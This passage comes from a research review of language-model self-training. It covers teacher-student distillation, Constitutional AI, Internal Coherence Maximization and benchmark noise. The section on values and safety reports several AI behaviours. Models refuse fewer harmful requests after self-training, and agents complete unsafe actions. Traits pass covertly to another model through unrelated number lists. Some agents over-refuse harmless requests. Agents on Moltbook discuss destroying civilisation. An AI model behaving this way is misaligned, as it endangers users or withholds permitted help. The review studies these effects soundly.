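The last row of the table is puzzling because accuracy fell almost to zero. A frozen teacher with exactly the same prompt as the student would initially make the same predictions, so training should leave the student unchanged. A difference in the prompt's wording or the capped loss may have caused the drop. If so, some of the apparent benefit of a worked solution could come from preventing it.

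Ichihara and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so small differences between conditions mean little. They also tested only mathematics, using OPSD's set-up. Matching an error message to its program may matter more than matching a solution to its problem, and a similar swap of error messages between programs would test this.

### Giving the teacher less, or teaching it differently

The simplest remedy is to show the teacher less information. Kaur and colleagues found that showing only the final answer did less harm than showing the full solution, though it also gave smaller gains on short answers. Kim and colleagues removed the long reasoning from the solution, which reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. Asking the teacher to express more uncertainty helped only slightly.

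At least one released model was trained using hints. According to Kaur and colleagues, Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, described the method when it announced its coding model Composer 2.5 in May 2026. The teacher gets a brief text hint in its context, and the model, which doesn't get the hint, is trained to match the teacher's predictions. Gemma 2 and Qwen3 also learned from a teacher's scores on their own answers, but Ichihara and colleagues describe those teachers as separate models.

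Other methods filter the teacher's signal. *TeachBack* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three. AD-OPSD keeps the student close to the original model at tokens where imitation is risky. RLCSD compares the effects of correct and incorrect hints to cancel style changes unrelated to correctness. Purified OPSD subtracts the part of the signal that comes from the reference alone.

TeachBack changes the teacher as well. It shows the teacher only the last part of a solution, presented as optional notes, and has it write a complete answer. A loss like DPO's then trains the model to prefer the teacher's answer when given only the question, and the student's answer when also given the notes. The second preference keeps the teacher from skipping the exploration that a student needs.

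On AMC 2023 and the two AIME tests, TeachBack raised the average score from 53.2% to 57.5% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 77.4% to 79.9% for Qwen3-8B. In the same experiment, OPSD scored 52.4% and 77.6%, close to the untrained models. In a separate comparison on the 1.7B model, training on the first preference alone gave 45.4%, while training on the second alone gave 54.0%, as high as the best mixture. Preserving the student's way of reasoning therefore seems to have mattered more than imitating better-informed answers.

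### Repeated updates and a moving teacher

The student writes new answers at every training step in these methods, so each step is like a short round. A frozen teacher resembles the fixed target in SPIN, but its predictions change with the student's answers and the feedback on them. Updating the teacher might improve the target further, or it might pass the student's new faults back to the student.

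Hübotter and colleagues found a small benefit on programming from letting the teacher partly follow the student. The best score within 90 steps was 48.8% with a frozen teacher, 49.3% with one that slowly followed the student, and 50.6% with one that mixed the current and original models. Using the current student as the teacher gave only 36.1%, and training eventually diverged. The student ended up more accurate than the initial teacher had been, even with the teacher's extra information.

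On mathematics, by contrast, Kim and colleagues found that even a slowly updated teacher made answers shorter and less accurate than a frozen one did. A student trained to sound confident becomes a more confident teacher, which then trains the next student to express even less doubt. Song and Zheng report the same split, with slow updates working best for SDFT and a frozen teacher working best for OPCD.

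Neither choice has yet produced steady improvement over a long run. OPSD's published results cover only 100 steps. Ichihara and colleagues also saw performance deteriorate with longer training when the teacher was given unrelated solutions, so hiding the answer doesn't prevent the decline.

### Teachers with a better view of the image

For a vision-language model, the extra information can be a clearer view of the image. Song and Zheng describe Vision-OPD, in which the teacher receives a close-up of the relevant part of an image while the student receives the whole image. Another method, which gives the student a corrupted image and the teacher a clean one, improved results on ordinary images without using correct answers. SeVa used a similar contrast in 2024, but to produce worse answers that the model was trained to avoid.

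These methods tie the training signal to the image more directly than voting does, because the teacher and student are given different inputs. But a more accurate teacher doesn't always train a better student. In GUI-SD, which trains models to find items on a screen, the student learned more when the teacher was given a box drawn around the target than when it was given the coordinates in text, even though the teacher was less accurate with the box. A student can also learn to refer to information that only the teacher was given. SpatialOPSD, a method for spatial reasoning, was most accurate when it left phrases from the hidden solution out of the training signal.

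## What self-training does to a model's values and safety

Most papers on self-training measure only capability, such as whether a model solves more problems or describes a picture more accurately. Developers also want a model to behave as they intend, for example by refusing to help with a crime, and training can improve either one while damaging the other. Yuan and colleagues, who had a model grade its own answers, ran no safety evaluation.

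### Constitutional AI: principles in place of labels

Anthropic made an early attempt to improve a model's behaviour through its own judgements. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels marking harmful answers. Instead, they wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a model applied them.

Bai and colleagues started the first stage with an assistant trained only to be helpful. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They then prompted the model to criticise its answer using one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and to rewrite it. In the new answer, the model called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. It made four such revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts, of which crowdworkers had written 42,496 and a model had written the rest.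 The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a pretrained model judged which one better followed a randomly chosen principle. The judge's probabilities served as the labels, so a 70% preference for the first answer counted as 0.7 rather than 1. The researchers added about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a preference model on the combined data, and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

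Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. It also explained its objections, whereas the other assistant often gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", because the crowdworkers who labelled its training data had rewarded them. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since Bai and colleagues told the evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

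Each revision raised the harmlessness score but lowered the helpfulness score. With too much reinforcement learning, the assistant became harsh or answered most hostile prompts by telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The written critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and skipping them made little difference for large models. The method therefore seems to rely mainly on the model's existing ability to recognise a less harmful answer when asked for one.

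The principles don't define harm. Under one of them, the model picks the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give, relying on what it learned in pretraining to judge what such a person would say. The researchers chose the concept and supplied a few worked examples, and crowdworkers supplied the helpfulness labels and many of the prompts. Bai and colleagues say that they chose the principles ad hoc and that a wider group should revise them.

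Later work uses the model's failures in training. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) applies self-play to safety and has the model return to past attempts that earned low rewards. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) collects an agent's failures, has the model propose repairs, and trains on the repairs that score well. It repeats the process because each new model fails in different ways. Outside verifiers score security, usefulness, control of the agent's actions, and whether the agent avoids refusing harmless requests.

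### Internal Coherence Maximization: labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed even the human labels for helpfulness. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a set of examples and then trains it on those labels. It looks for labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

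$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

The sum is high if the model can confidently predict each label after seeing all the others. The second term, $\mathcal I(D)$, counts logical contradictions, such as calling A better than B and B better than A. Without it, the search can give every example the same label, which makes the labels easy to predict but useless.

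Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. The contradiction term allows only one claim in each pair to be true. Judging honesty and correct code more harmless gives a high score because, as the model understands harmlessness, each judgment makes the other more likely. Judging honesty and cheating more harmless gives a lower score.

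Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It fixes any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ decreases as the search goes on. This lets the search recover from a poor start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, final accuracy dropped only moderately.

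The table compares models trained on ICM's labels with the same models trained on other labels. The tasks are to identify correct mathematics solutions, true statements, the better of two assistant answers, and which of two blog posts a man wrote. All figures are percent accuracy.

| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels (human labels for Alpaca) | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
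| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Alpaca (better answer) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

ICM beat human labels on Alpaca, where each training label came from one person but the correct test answers came from a majority of four people. This shows that ICM can beat noisy human labels, but not that the model understands helpfulness better than people do. ICM also did much better than human labels on the gender task, where human annotators were right only 60% of the time.

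Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it for reinforcement learning. The assistant scored about the same on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. The scores came from a Claude 4 Opus reward model, so they reflect another Anthropic model's preferences and are weak evidence about safety in use.

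The results for the reward models themselves are less favourable. With 5,000 pairs each, the Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM. On two difficult test sets, it reached 66% accuracy, while most of the others were close to chance.

ICM can't teach a concept that the model doesn't already associate with the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance because the model didn't already associate mentions of the sun with better poems. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result, that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generates the correct data.

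### Fewer refusals after training on harmless tasks

Constitutional AI and ICM aim to improve a model's behaviour. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied how training for capability affects behaviour. They tested models before and after training with Absolute Zero, in which a model writes and solves its own programming tasks. The first three columns show the percentage of safe responses to sets of harmful requests, and the last shows the percentage of harmful code requests that the model refused.

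| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell, and the two largest drops were on harmful code, the area closest to the training tasks. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training on the two 7B models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps, even though the self-written tasks contained no openly harmful material. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one 7B model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before self-training.

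SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by setting itself harder tasks, also became less safe. The share of tests in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Shao and colleagues found that it no longer avoided phishing sites.

The Absolute Zero models refused only about a third of the requests for harmful code before self-training, so they may not represent assistants with thorough safety training. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) started with three small instruction-tuned models that refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests, and trained them for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and with another self-training method. Refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps, then levelled off at 70% to 75%.

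These comparisons don't show that self-written data is the cause, because earlier research found that ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safety, even when users don't intend it. To test whether self-written data makes a difference, researchers would need to give the same model an equal amount of training on human-written tasks. Either kind of training could weaken safety if it includes no harmful requests, because nothing then rewards the model for continuing to refuse them, and changes that help with programming can alter its refusals as a side effect.

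Small tests can also give a false alarm. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attributes an apparent ten-point fall in refusals after self-training to a test that was too small. The fall of about 25 points that Liu and colleagues measured is unlikely to be due to chance, because their test had 520 requests and a margin of error of about four points.

Safety also declines in agents that change in other ways. *SEABench* (2026) found safety failures in 32% of 3,435 attempts by self-evolving agents, compared with 24% for agents that had not evolved. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it read strategies saved from earlier tasks, even though its parameters did not change. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that safety declined even when the stored experience was harmless. Adding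 examples of refusals helped, but then the agents refused too many harmless requests.

### Must isolated agents become unsafe?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a stronger claim. They argue that a group of agents can't keep improving itself, remain cut off from people and stay safe all at once. Let $\pi^*$ be the distribution of outputs that people would consider safe, and $\Theta_t$ the agents' parameters after round $t$. If the agents learn only from their own outputs, then

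$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1})\le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much the parameters reveal about the human standard. This is the data-processing inequality applied to safety. If a rare kind of safe response is missing from one round's data, nothing in that round preserves it.

The inequality allows the information to stay the same, so it doesn't prove that safety must decline. It also concerns what the parameters contain, which can differ from how the agents behave. It applies to mathematics too, where sharpening can still raise a model's accuracy. To derive a decline, Wang and colleagues also assume that a kind of response becomes less likely whenever the data contains nothing similar. That is plausible for refusals in a loop that trains only on mathematics, but less so in one that regularly trains on refusals.

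In one experiment, researchers ran two systems built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In the first, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the second, agents discussed topics and saved summaries to memory. The researchers then used an automated attack to try to get harmful answers to 50 requests. In the reinforcement-learning system, the average harmfulness of answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and answers became less truthful. The memory system's resistance to attacks fell more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster. The attack already worked well at the start, so the experiment shows a vulnerable model getting somewhat worse.

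Wang and colleagues also describe conversations on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents added to an invented religion and joined a discussion about destroying human civilisation. These are selected examples from an open website, so they can't show what isolation does.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Checking self-written training data for harmful content may not be enough to make it safe. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could pass on a trait to another model with the same base through data unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then used a program to remove everything except correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" on what was left. Afterwards, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often.

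In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models with 10,000 lists per run. They varied the rank of the LoRA adapters, which sets how many parameters the training can change. Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared.

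The effect also depended on the prompt. The student had been trained with a standard opening instruction that named it as Qwen, and when the researchers left this instruction out of the test, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on traits dependably. However, Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service fine-tunes models.

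In self-training, the teacher and student always share a base model, and some methods use LoRA. But the student in these experiments learned a new trait because the teacher had an instruction that the student lacked. When a model trains on a fair sample of its own outputs, the expected update is zero, so the training can't systematically strengthen a trait the model already has. The risk is greater in methods that give the teacher extra text or select which outputs to keep.

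### Would a flawed value strengthen itself?

A model that judges its own answers could reward its own faults. Suppose a model flatters the user in 30% of its answers and scores flattering answers one point higher than honest ones. As with a majority answer under a vote reward, three ideal rounds of reinforcement learning with $\beta=1$ would raise the share of flattering answers to 54%, 76% and then 90%. The model's average score would also rise, so it would not reveal the problem.

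ICM could have the same problem. In the example about honesty and correct code, labels that favor lying and cheating are just as consistent with each other as the correct labels. They score lower only because of the model's understanding of "harmless". If a model had this concept backwards, the wrong labels would score higher and the search would choose them.

This argument applies when the flaw is in the model's judgement. It doesn't fit Constitutional AI, which began with an assistant that gave harmful advice but could recognise the harm when asked, so its judgements improved its behaviour. The drift in Absolute Zero doesn't fit either, because Python code decided the rewards and the model never had to approve of a harmful answer. None of these experiments gave a model a flawed value and then let it judge itself over many rounds. The closest evidence comes from meta-rewarding, where the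 judge's bias towards high scores grew sharply in one round, though that bias was unrelated to ethics.

Written principles can keep self-training from just reinforcing a model's existing behavior if the model understands the principles correctly but doesn't yet follow them. They help less if the model misunderstands them, since the same model, or a closely related one, interprets them. Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM to label which answers follow a human-written constitution, but say that people would still need to check that the model interprets the constitution as intended.

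Another approach is to limit changes to the parts of the model that produce refusals. Liu and colleagues identify the internal features that contribute most to refusals, less than 2% of the total, and add a training penalty for changing them. They report that this preserved refusals much better than adding a safety reward, with little loss of capability. They also prove that the refusal rate stays close to its original value as long as those features change little. The same method would preserve a model's flawed values as effectively as its good behaviour.

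Correcting a flawed value takes information from outside the model, and that information can be wrong too, as when crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers. But an outside standard doesn't change every time the model does, and people can revise it. Bai and colleagues, for example, noticed the evasiveness and changed their instructions to the evaluators.

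## Testing whether the gains are real and whether they compound (2026)

Most of the results so far come from testing a model before and after training. The difference between the two scores can be partly due to chance, better formatting and habits that almost any training would have brought out. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured the size of these effects. Some also examined whether self-training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do (*amplification*) or whether each round makes further progress possible (*compounding*).

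### How an unchanged model can seem to improve

*Phantom Gains* (Xu et al., August 2026) tested Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 MATH-500 problems without training it further. Both runs used greedy decoding, which in principle gives the same answer every time. Even so, six problems went from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong. Most such changes arise because servers process many requests together. In a separate check, sending requests one at a time reduced changed results from 16 to 4. Judging each problem by 128 sampled answers, rather than one, reduced the 15 changes in the first comparison to one.

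Training also adds noise. Three runs of majority-vote training that differed only in their random seed changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points, so the first run alone would have looked like an improvement.

Picking the best checkpoint turns noise into an apparent gain. Suppose a model solves each of 30 problems half the time, and training doesn't change that rate. If researchers test ten checkpoints with one answer per problem, the highest score will average about 64%.

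Formatting can make training look better or worse than it is. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a larger model's solutions, it copied that model's long-winded style. The share of answers cut off by the token limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%, so the most effective training in the study looked like the most harmful. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples.

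### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500. Rewarding agreement with the true answers raised its score by 29.1 points, and rewarding agreement with the original model's majority vote raised it by 27.1. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, rewarding responses at random by 21.4, and rewarding any response with a boxed answer by 13.8. On this model and test, the gain from random rewards was almost four fifths as large as the gain from majority voting.

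The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. The OLMo2 models improved substantially only when the reward was based on correct answers, and the Llama models often stayed level or got worse with uninformative rewards. TTRL, which rewards a model for matching its own most common answer, also worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others, although the TTRL paper had reported gains on Llama 3.1 8B.

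Much of the difference comes from what Shao and colleagues call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its solutions and predicts the output, since it can't run the code. The table shows how code reasoning relates to accuracy on MATH-500 before training. The last column gives accuracy when the researchers started each response with "Let's solve this using Python." All figures are percentages.

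| Model | Accuracy | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Accuracy when made to use Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 | 22.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4 | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 18.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | 0 | | | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8 | 0 | | | 15.2 |

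After training with random or wrong rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 90% of its answers. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of its gain came from problems on which it switched from words to code. Qwen2.5-7B did better without code, and 94% of its gain came from problems on which it switched from code to words.

Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can favour a habit because of clipping, a rule that limits how far training can move each token's probability before the model writes new answers. Without clipping, the pushes towards and away from a response should cancel, because GRPO's advantages average zero when the rewards are random. Suppose the limits are 20% up and 20% down. A token with a probability of 10% gets no further push up once it reaches 12%. A token at 90% can never reach its upper limit of 108%, so clipping never stops it from rising, but it gets no further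 push down once it falls to 72%. Random pushes therefore tend to make likely tokens likelier. In runs without clipping, the researchers saw no consistent gain over 650 steps, though individual runs rose or fell by chance.

Memorised test questions may also contribute to the gains. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards not based on true answers changed its accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 on newly generated arithmetic problems that couldn't have leaked into its training data, and only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the network's internals and argues that uninformative rewards activate memorised answers.

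These results cast doubt on many of the gains in earlier sections, because experiments with TTRL, Intuitor, R-Zero and most of the image methods relied heavily on Qwen models. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and adding a control run with uninformative rewards.

### Which gains survive a comparison with an untrained model?

To find out whether training adds abilities, researchers often count the problems the original model never solved and the trained model solved at least once. Xu and colleagues applied this count to an original model tested twice with no training in between, using 128 answers per problem in each test. The model appeared to have learned 7 of the 25 AIME problems it had missed in the first test. Chance would produce this result with problems the model solves very rarely. If it solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average,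 it has a 37% chance of never solving it in one test and a 63% chance of solving it at least once in the next.

Requiring two right answers instead of one removes all seven false discoveries, but over 110 pairs of tests of the untrained model, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of the missed problems as learned. Xu and colleagues therefore pooled eleven tests of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 answers per problem, and compared each trained model with this pool one problem at a time. To check the method, they held out each of the eleven tests in turn, treated it as a trained model, and found no improvements in any of them.

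They then trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds of 256 problems, varying the source of the judgements or solutions. The teacher was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They tested on the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026, including 22 that the untrained model had solved at most five times in its 1,408 attempts. Where there are three figures, each comes from a different seed.

| Training | Change in accuracy (points) | Improved among 22 rarely solved problems | Improved among the other 38 |
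|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 | 17, 3, 4 |
| Own solutions, answer key | +1.8 | 2 | 9 |
| Majority vote as a reinforcement-learning reward | +1.6 | 1 | 11 |
| Teacher's solutions, answer key | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 | 26, 26, 25 |

Self-training improved the model's results on some problems, but mostly ones it already solved fairly often. The answer key was also an outside signal, but it helped little with rarely solved problems because it could only select from what the model wrote, whereas the teacher supplied solutions the model would seldom have found. On the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the teacher's advantage was too small to rule out chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the teacher enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

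The average gain also hid losses on individual problems. On 1,163 problems chosen because the model solved them about half the time, training with the answer key raised accuracy by 5.6 points. But 106 of them went from mostly solved to mostly unsolved, compared with about 8 for an untrained model. With majority-vote training, 88 did. The losses would be smaller on an ordinary test because these problems were borderline.

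The reinforcement-learning runs ended in training collapse with all three seeds. In one run, the share of correct votes rose from 77.9% to 85.1% while the share of test answers that hit the token limit rose from 47% to 96%.

The study covers one model, with LoRA adapters and about 270 training steps, so it can't show what a much longer run would do.

### The pass@k crossover

Strozzi studied the same question in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (June 2026), in a setting where checking an answer takes almost no effort. The tasks use a small programming language for transforming text, similar to the Excel feature that fills in a column from a few examples. To create a task, a generator writes a random program and runs it on names, dates or email addresses. The model is given two of the resulting input-output pairs and has to write a program that also works on the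 hidden pairs.

The model was Qwen3-4B, already trained to write such programs with up to three parts. In each round, it attempted new tasks, an interpreter ran its programs, and Strozzi trained it on the programs that gave the right output on every example. Strozzi used no larger model. The easy test had programs with up to three parts, and the hard test up to four.

Over four separate training runs, pass@8 on the easy test rose by an average of 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the hard test, it rose by 5.1 points and then 2.8. Strozzi writes that gains slowed in every run, although the run with the most detailed published results gained eight hard tasks in each round.

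The number of attempts allowed decides which model looks better. These are the percentages of tasks solved by the starting model and by the model after two rounds:

| Model | Easy, pass@8 | Easy, pass@64 | Hard, pass@8 | Hard, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 46.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

The trained model did better than the starting model with eight attempts, but the starting model did better with 64 in all four runs. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2024. Training makes some solutions more likely and others less likely, which helps when the model has few attempts but hurts when it has many.

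The loss of variety didn't show in the training data. The average number of different correct programs collected per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05, even as the trained model solved fewer tasks in 64 attempts.

Strozzi counts a result as amplification if gains don't accelerate and the trained model's pass@8 stays below what the original model reaches with many attempts. By this standard, the experiment shows amplification. But it ran for only two rounds, and the pass@8 comparison puts the trained model at a disadvantage because it gets far fewer attempts. The comparison at 64 attempts each is fairer and also suggests amplification. Strozzi also notes that this method trains only on successes and doesn't encourage exploration. Strozzi's main counter-example is ProRL, a 2025 experiment that used much longer reinforcement learning on varied tasks. Its training raised pass@k at every $k$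 tested, and the trained model solved problems that the original model had never solved.

### Logic puzzles with and without true labels

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (ICML 2026), Qi, Baby and colleagues measured how closely a model's own judgements match the true labels. They used puzzles in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the model has to work out who is who from what they say. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

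Google's Gemma 3 models wrote several answers to each puzzle and judged each answer repeatedly. Answers that a model consistently accepted were paired with answers it consistently rejected, forming preference pairs for DPO. The training puzzles involved two or three people, and the test puzzles involved two to eight.

One round of training raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score only slightly, from 7.8% to 8.4%. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, a relative gain of 31.2%, and the 12-billion-parameter model rose from 47.5% to 51.1%, close to the 27-billion-parameter model without this training. Each result is the model's best across four settings for how consistent the judgements had to be. The other three settings made the smallest model worse.

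The 4-billion-parameter model gained less from further rounds but still gained a great deal from true labels. All of these runs used the small puzzles for training, and the figures are percent accuracy.

| Training of the 4B model | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| One round of self-judging | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Two rounds | 74.2 | 46.9 | 20.3 | 43.3 |
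| Three rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| One round with true labels | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| One round of self-judging, then one with true labels | 82.4 | 58.6 | 30.2 | 53.2 |
| Two rounds of self-judging, then one with true labels | 85.0 | 61.9 | 25.0 | 52.6 |

Self-training on small puzzles therefore carried over to larger ones. But the third round added only 0.8 points with the best of its four settings, and the other three lowered the average. Qi and colleagues also tried training on small puzzles first and medium ones next, which reached 44.8%, compared with 53.3% when the second stage used true labels.

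The reported 8 to 13 point gap that remains between self-training and training on true labels is measured against the best results from any run that used true labels. After one round of each method, the gap was 5.9 points.

The larger model came closer to its results with true labels when it could revise its work. It marked its own answer as wrong, tried again, and trained on pairs that treated the first attempt as rejected and the second as preferred. The 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8% this way, compared with 53.6% with true labels. On the largest puzzles, it scored 27.5%, compared with 27.0% with true labels. The same method left the smallest model at 7.8%, partly because that model often changed right answers to wrong ones.

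Gains were smaller when the model trained on 20,000 general reasoning questions, many of which have no answer that a program can check. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables, but fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model can't reliably spot plausible but flawed reasoning in open-ended answers, but they had no true labels for these questions to test this directly. In the puzzle experiments, pass@32 stayed about the same while single-answer accuracy rose, which again suggests amplification.

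### Stopping when the data stops being new

If gains run out, it would help to know when to stop without needing an answer key. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, proposed a measure in September 2026 called *learnable information gain*. After each round, they train a small language model, with 160 million parameters, on the questions and answers from that round. They then measure how hard it finds the next round's text to predict. Let $\bar\ell$ be this model's average prediction error per token, and $\mathcal D_t$ the data from round $t$. The gain is

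$$C_t=\bar\ell(\mathcal D_t)-\bar\ell(\mathcal D_{t-1})$$

where the small model has learned from $\mathcal D_{t-1}$. If its error is 1.2 on the old data and 1.5 on the new, the gain is 0.3. Training stops once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. Their full method, ATRI, also gives more weight to questions and answers that the small model finds unusually hard to predict.

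To test the measure, they ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The gain reached zero in round 3. Accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4, then fell to 38.3% by round 8 and 28.9% by round 15. Over the same period, pass@8 fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, so the model became less reliable and also solved fewer problems within eight attempts. Accuracy rose, levelled off and declined with all six methods they tested, including Absolute Zero, which uses Python to check its answers. For each method, the gain fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

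Across these runs, accuracy averaged 46.3% with the stopping rule and 39.0% without it. Using the test answers to choose the best checkpoint would have given about 47.2%, so the rule achieved most of the benefit of early stopping without any labels.

However, the measure detects new text, which isn't the same as useful information. If the small model fits the old data perfectly, the gain equals

$$C_t=\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1})+H(p_t)-H(p_{t-1})$$

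where $p_t$ is the distribution of the data in round $t$ and $H$ is its entropy. Suppose a model gives two answers 60% and 40% of the time in one round, and 90% and 10% in the next. The KL divergence is positive, but entropy falls by more, so the gain is −0.12. It has the same value whether the model moved towards the right answer or the wrong one. The measure can therefore reach zero while successful sharpening is still under way, and a stream of new mistakes would keep it high. It worked as a warning in these experiments because repetitive data and falling accuracy went together.

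Stopping early also doesn't restore progress. The average on seven mathematics tests rose from 53.6% to 55.7% when Wang and colleagues added outside data after the stopping point, choosing examples that resembled the model's failures.

### Long runs with a proof checker

The strongest evidence for sustained improvement comes from formal mathematics. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a prover for about 200 rounds in Lean, a language where a program can check every step of a proof. They started with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open model already trained to write Lean proofs, and a fixed set of 3,323 problems.

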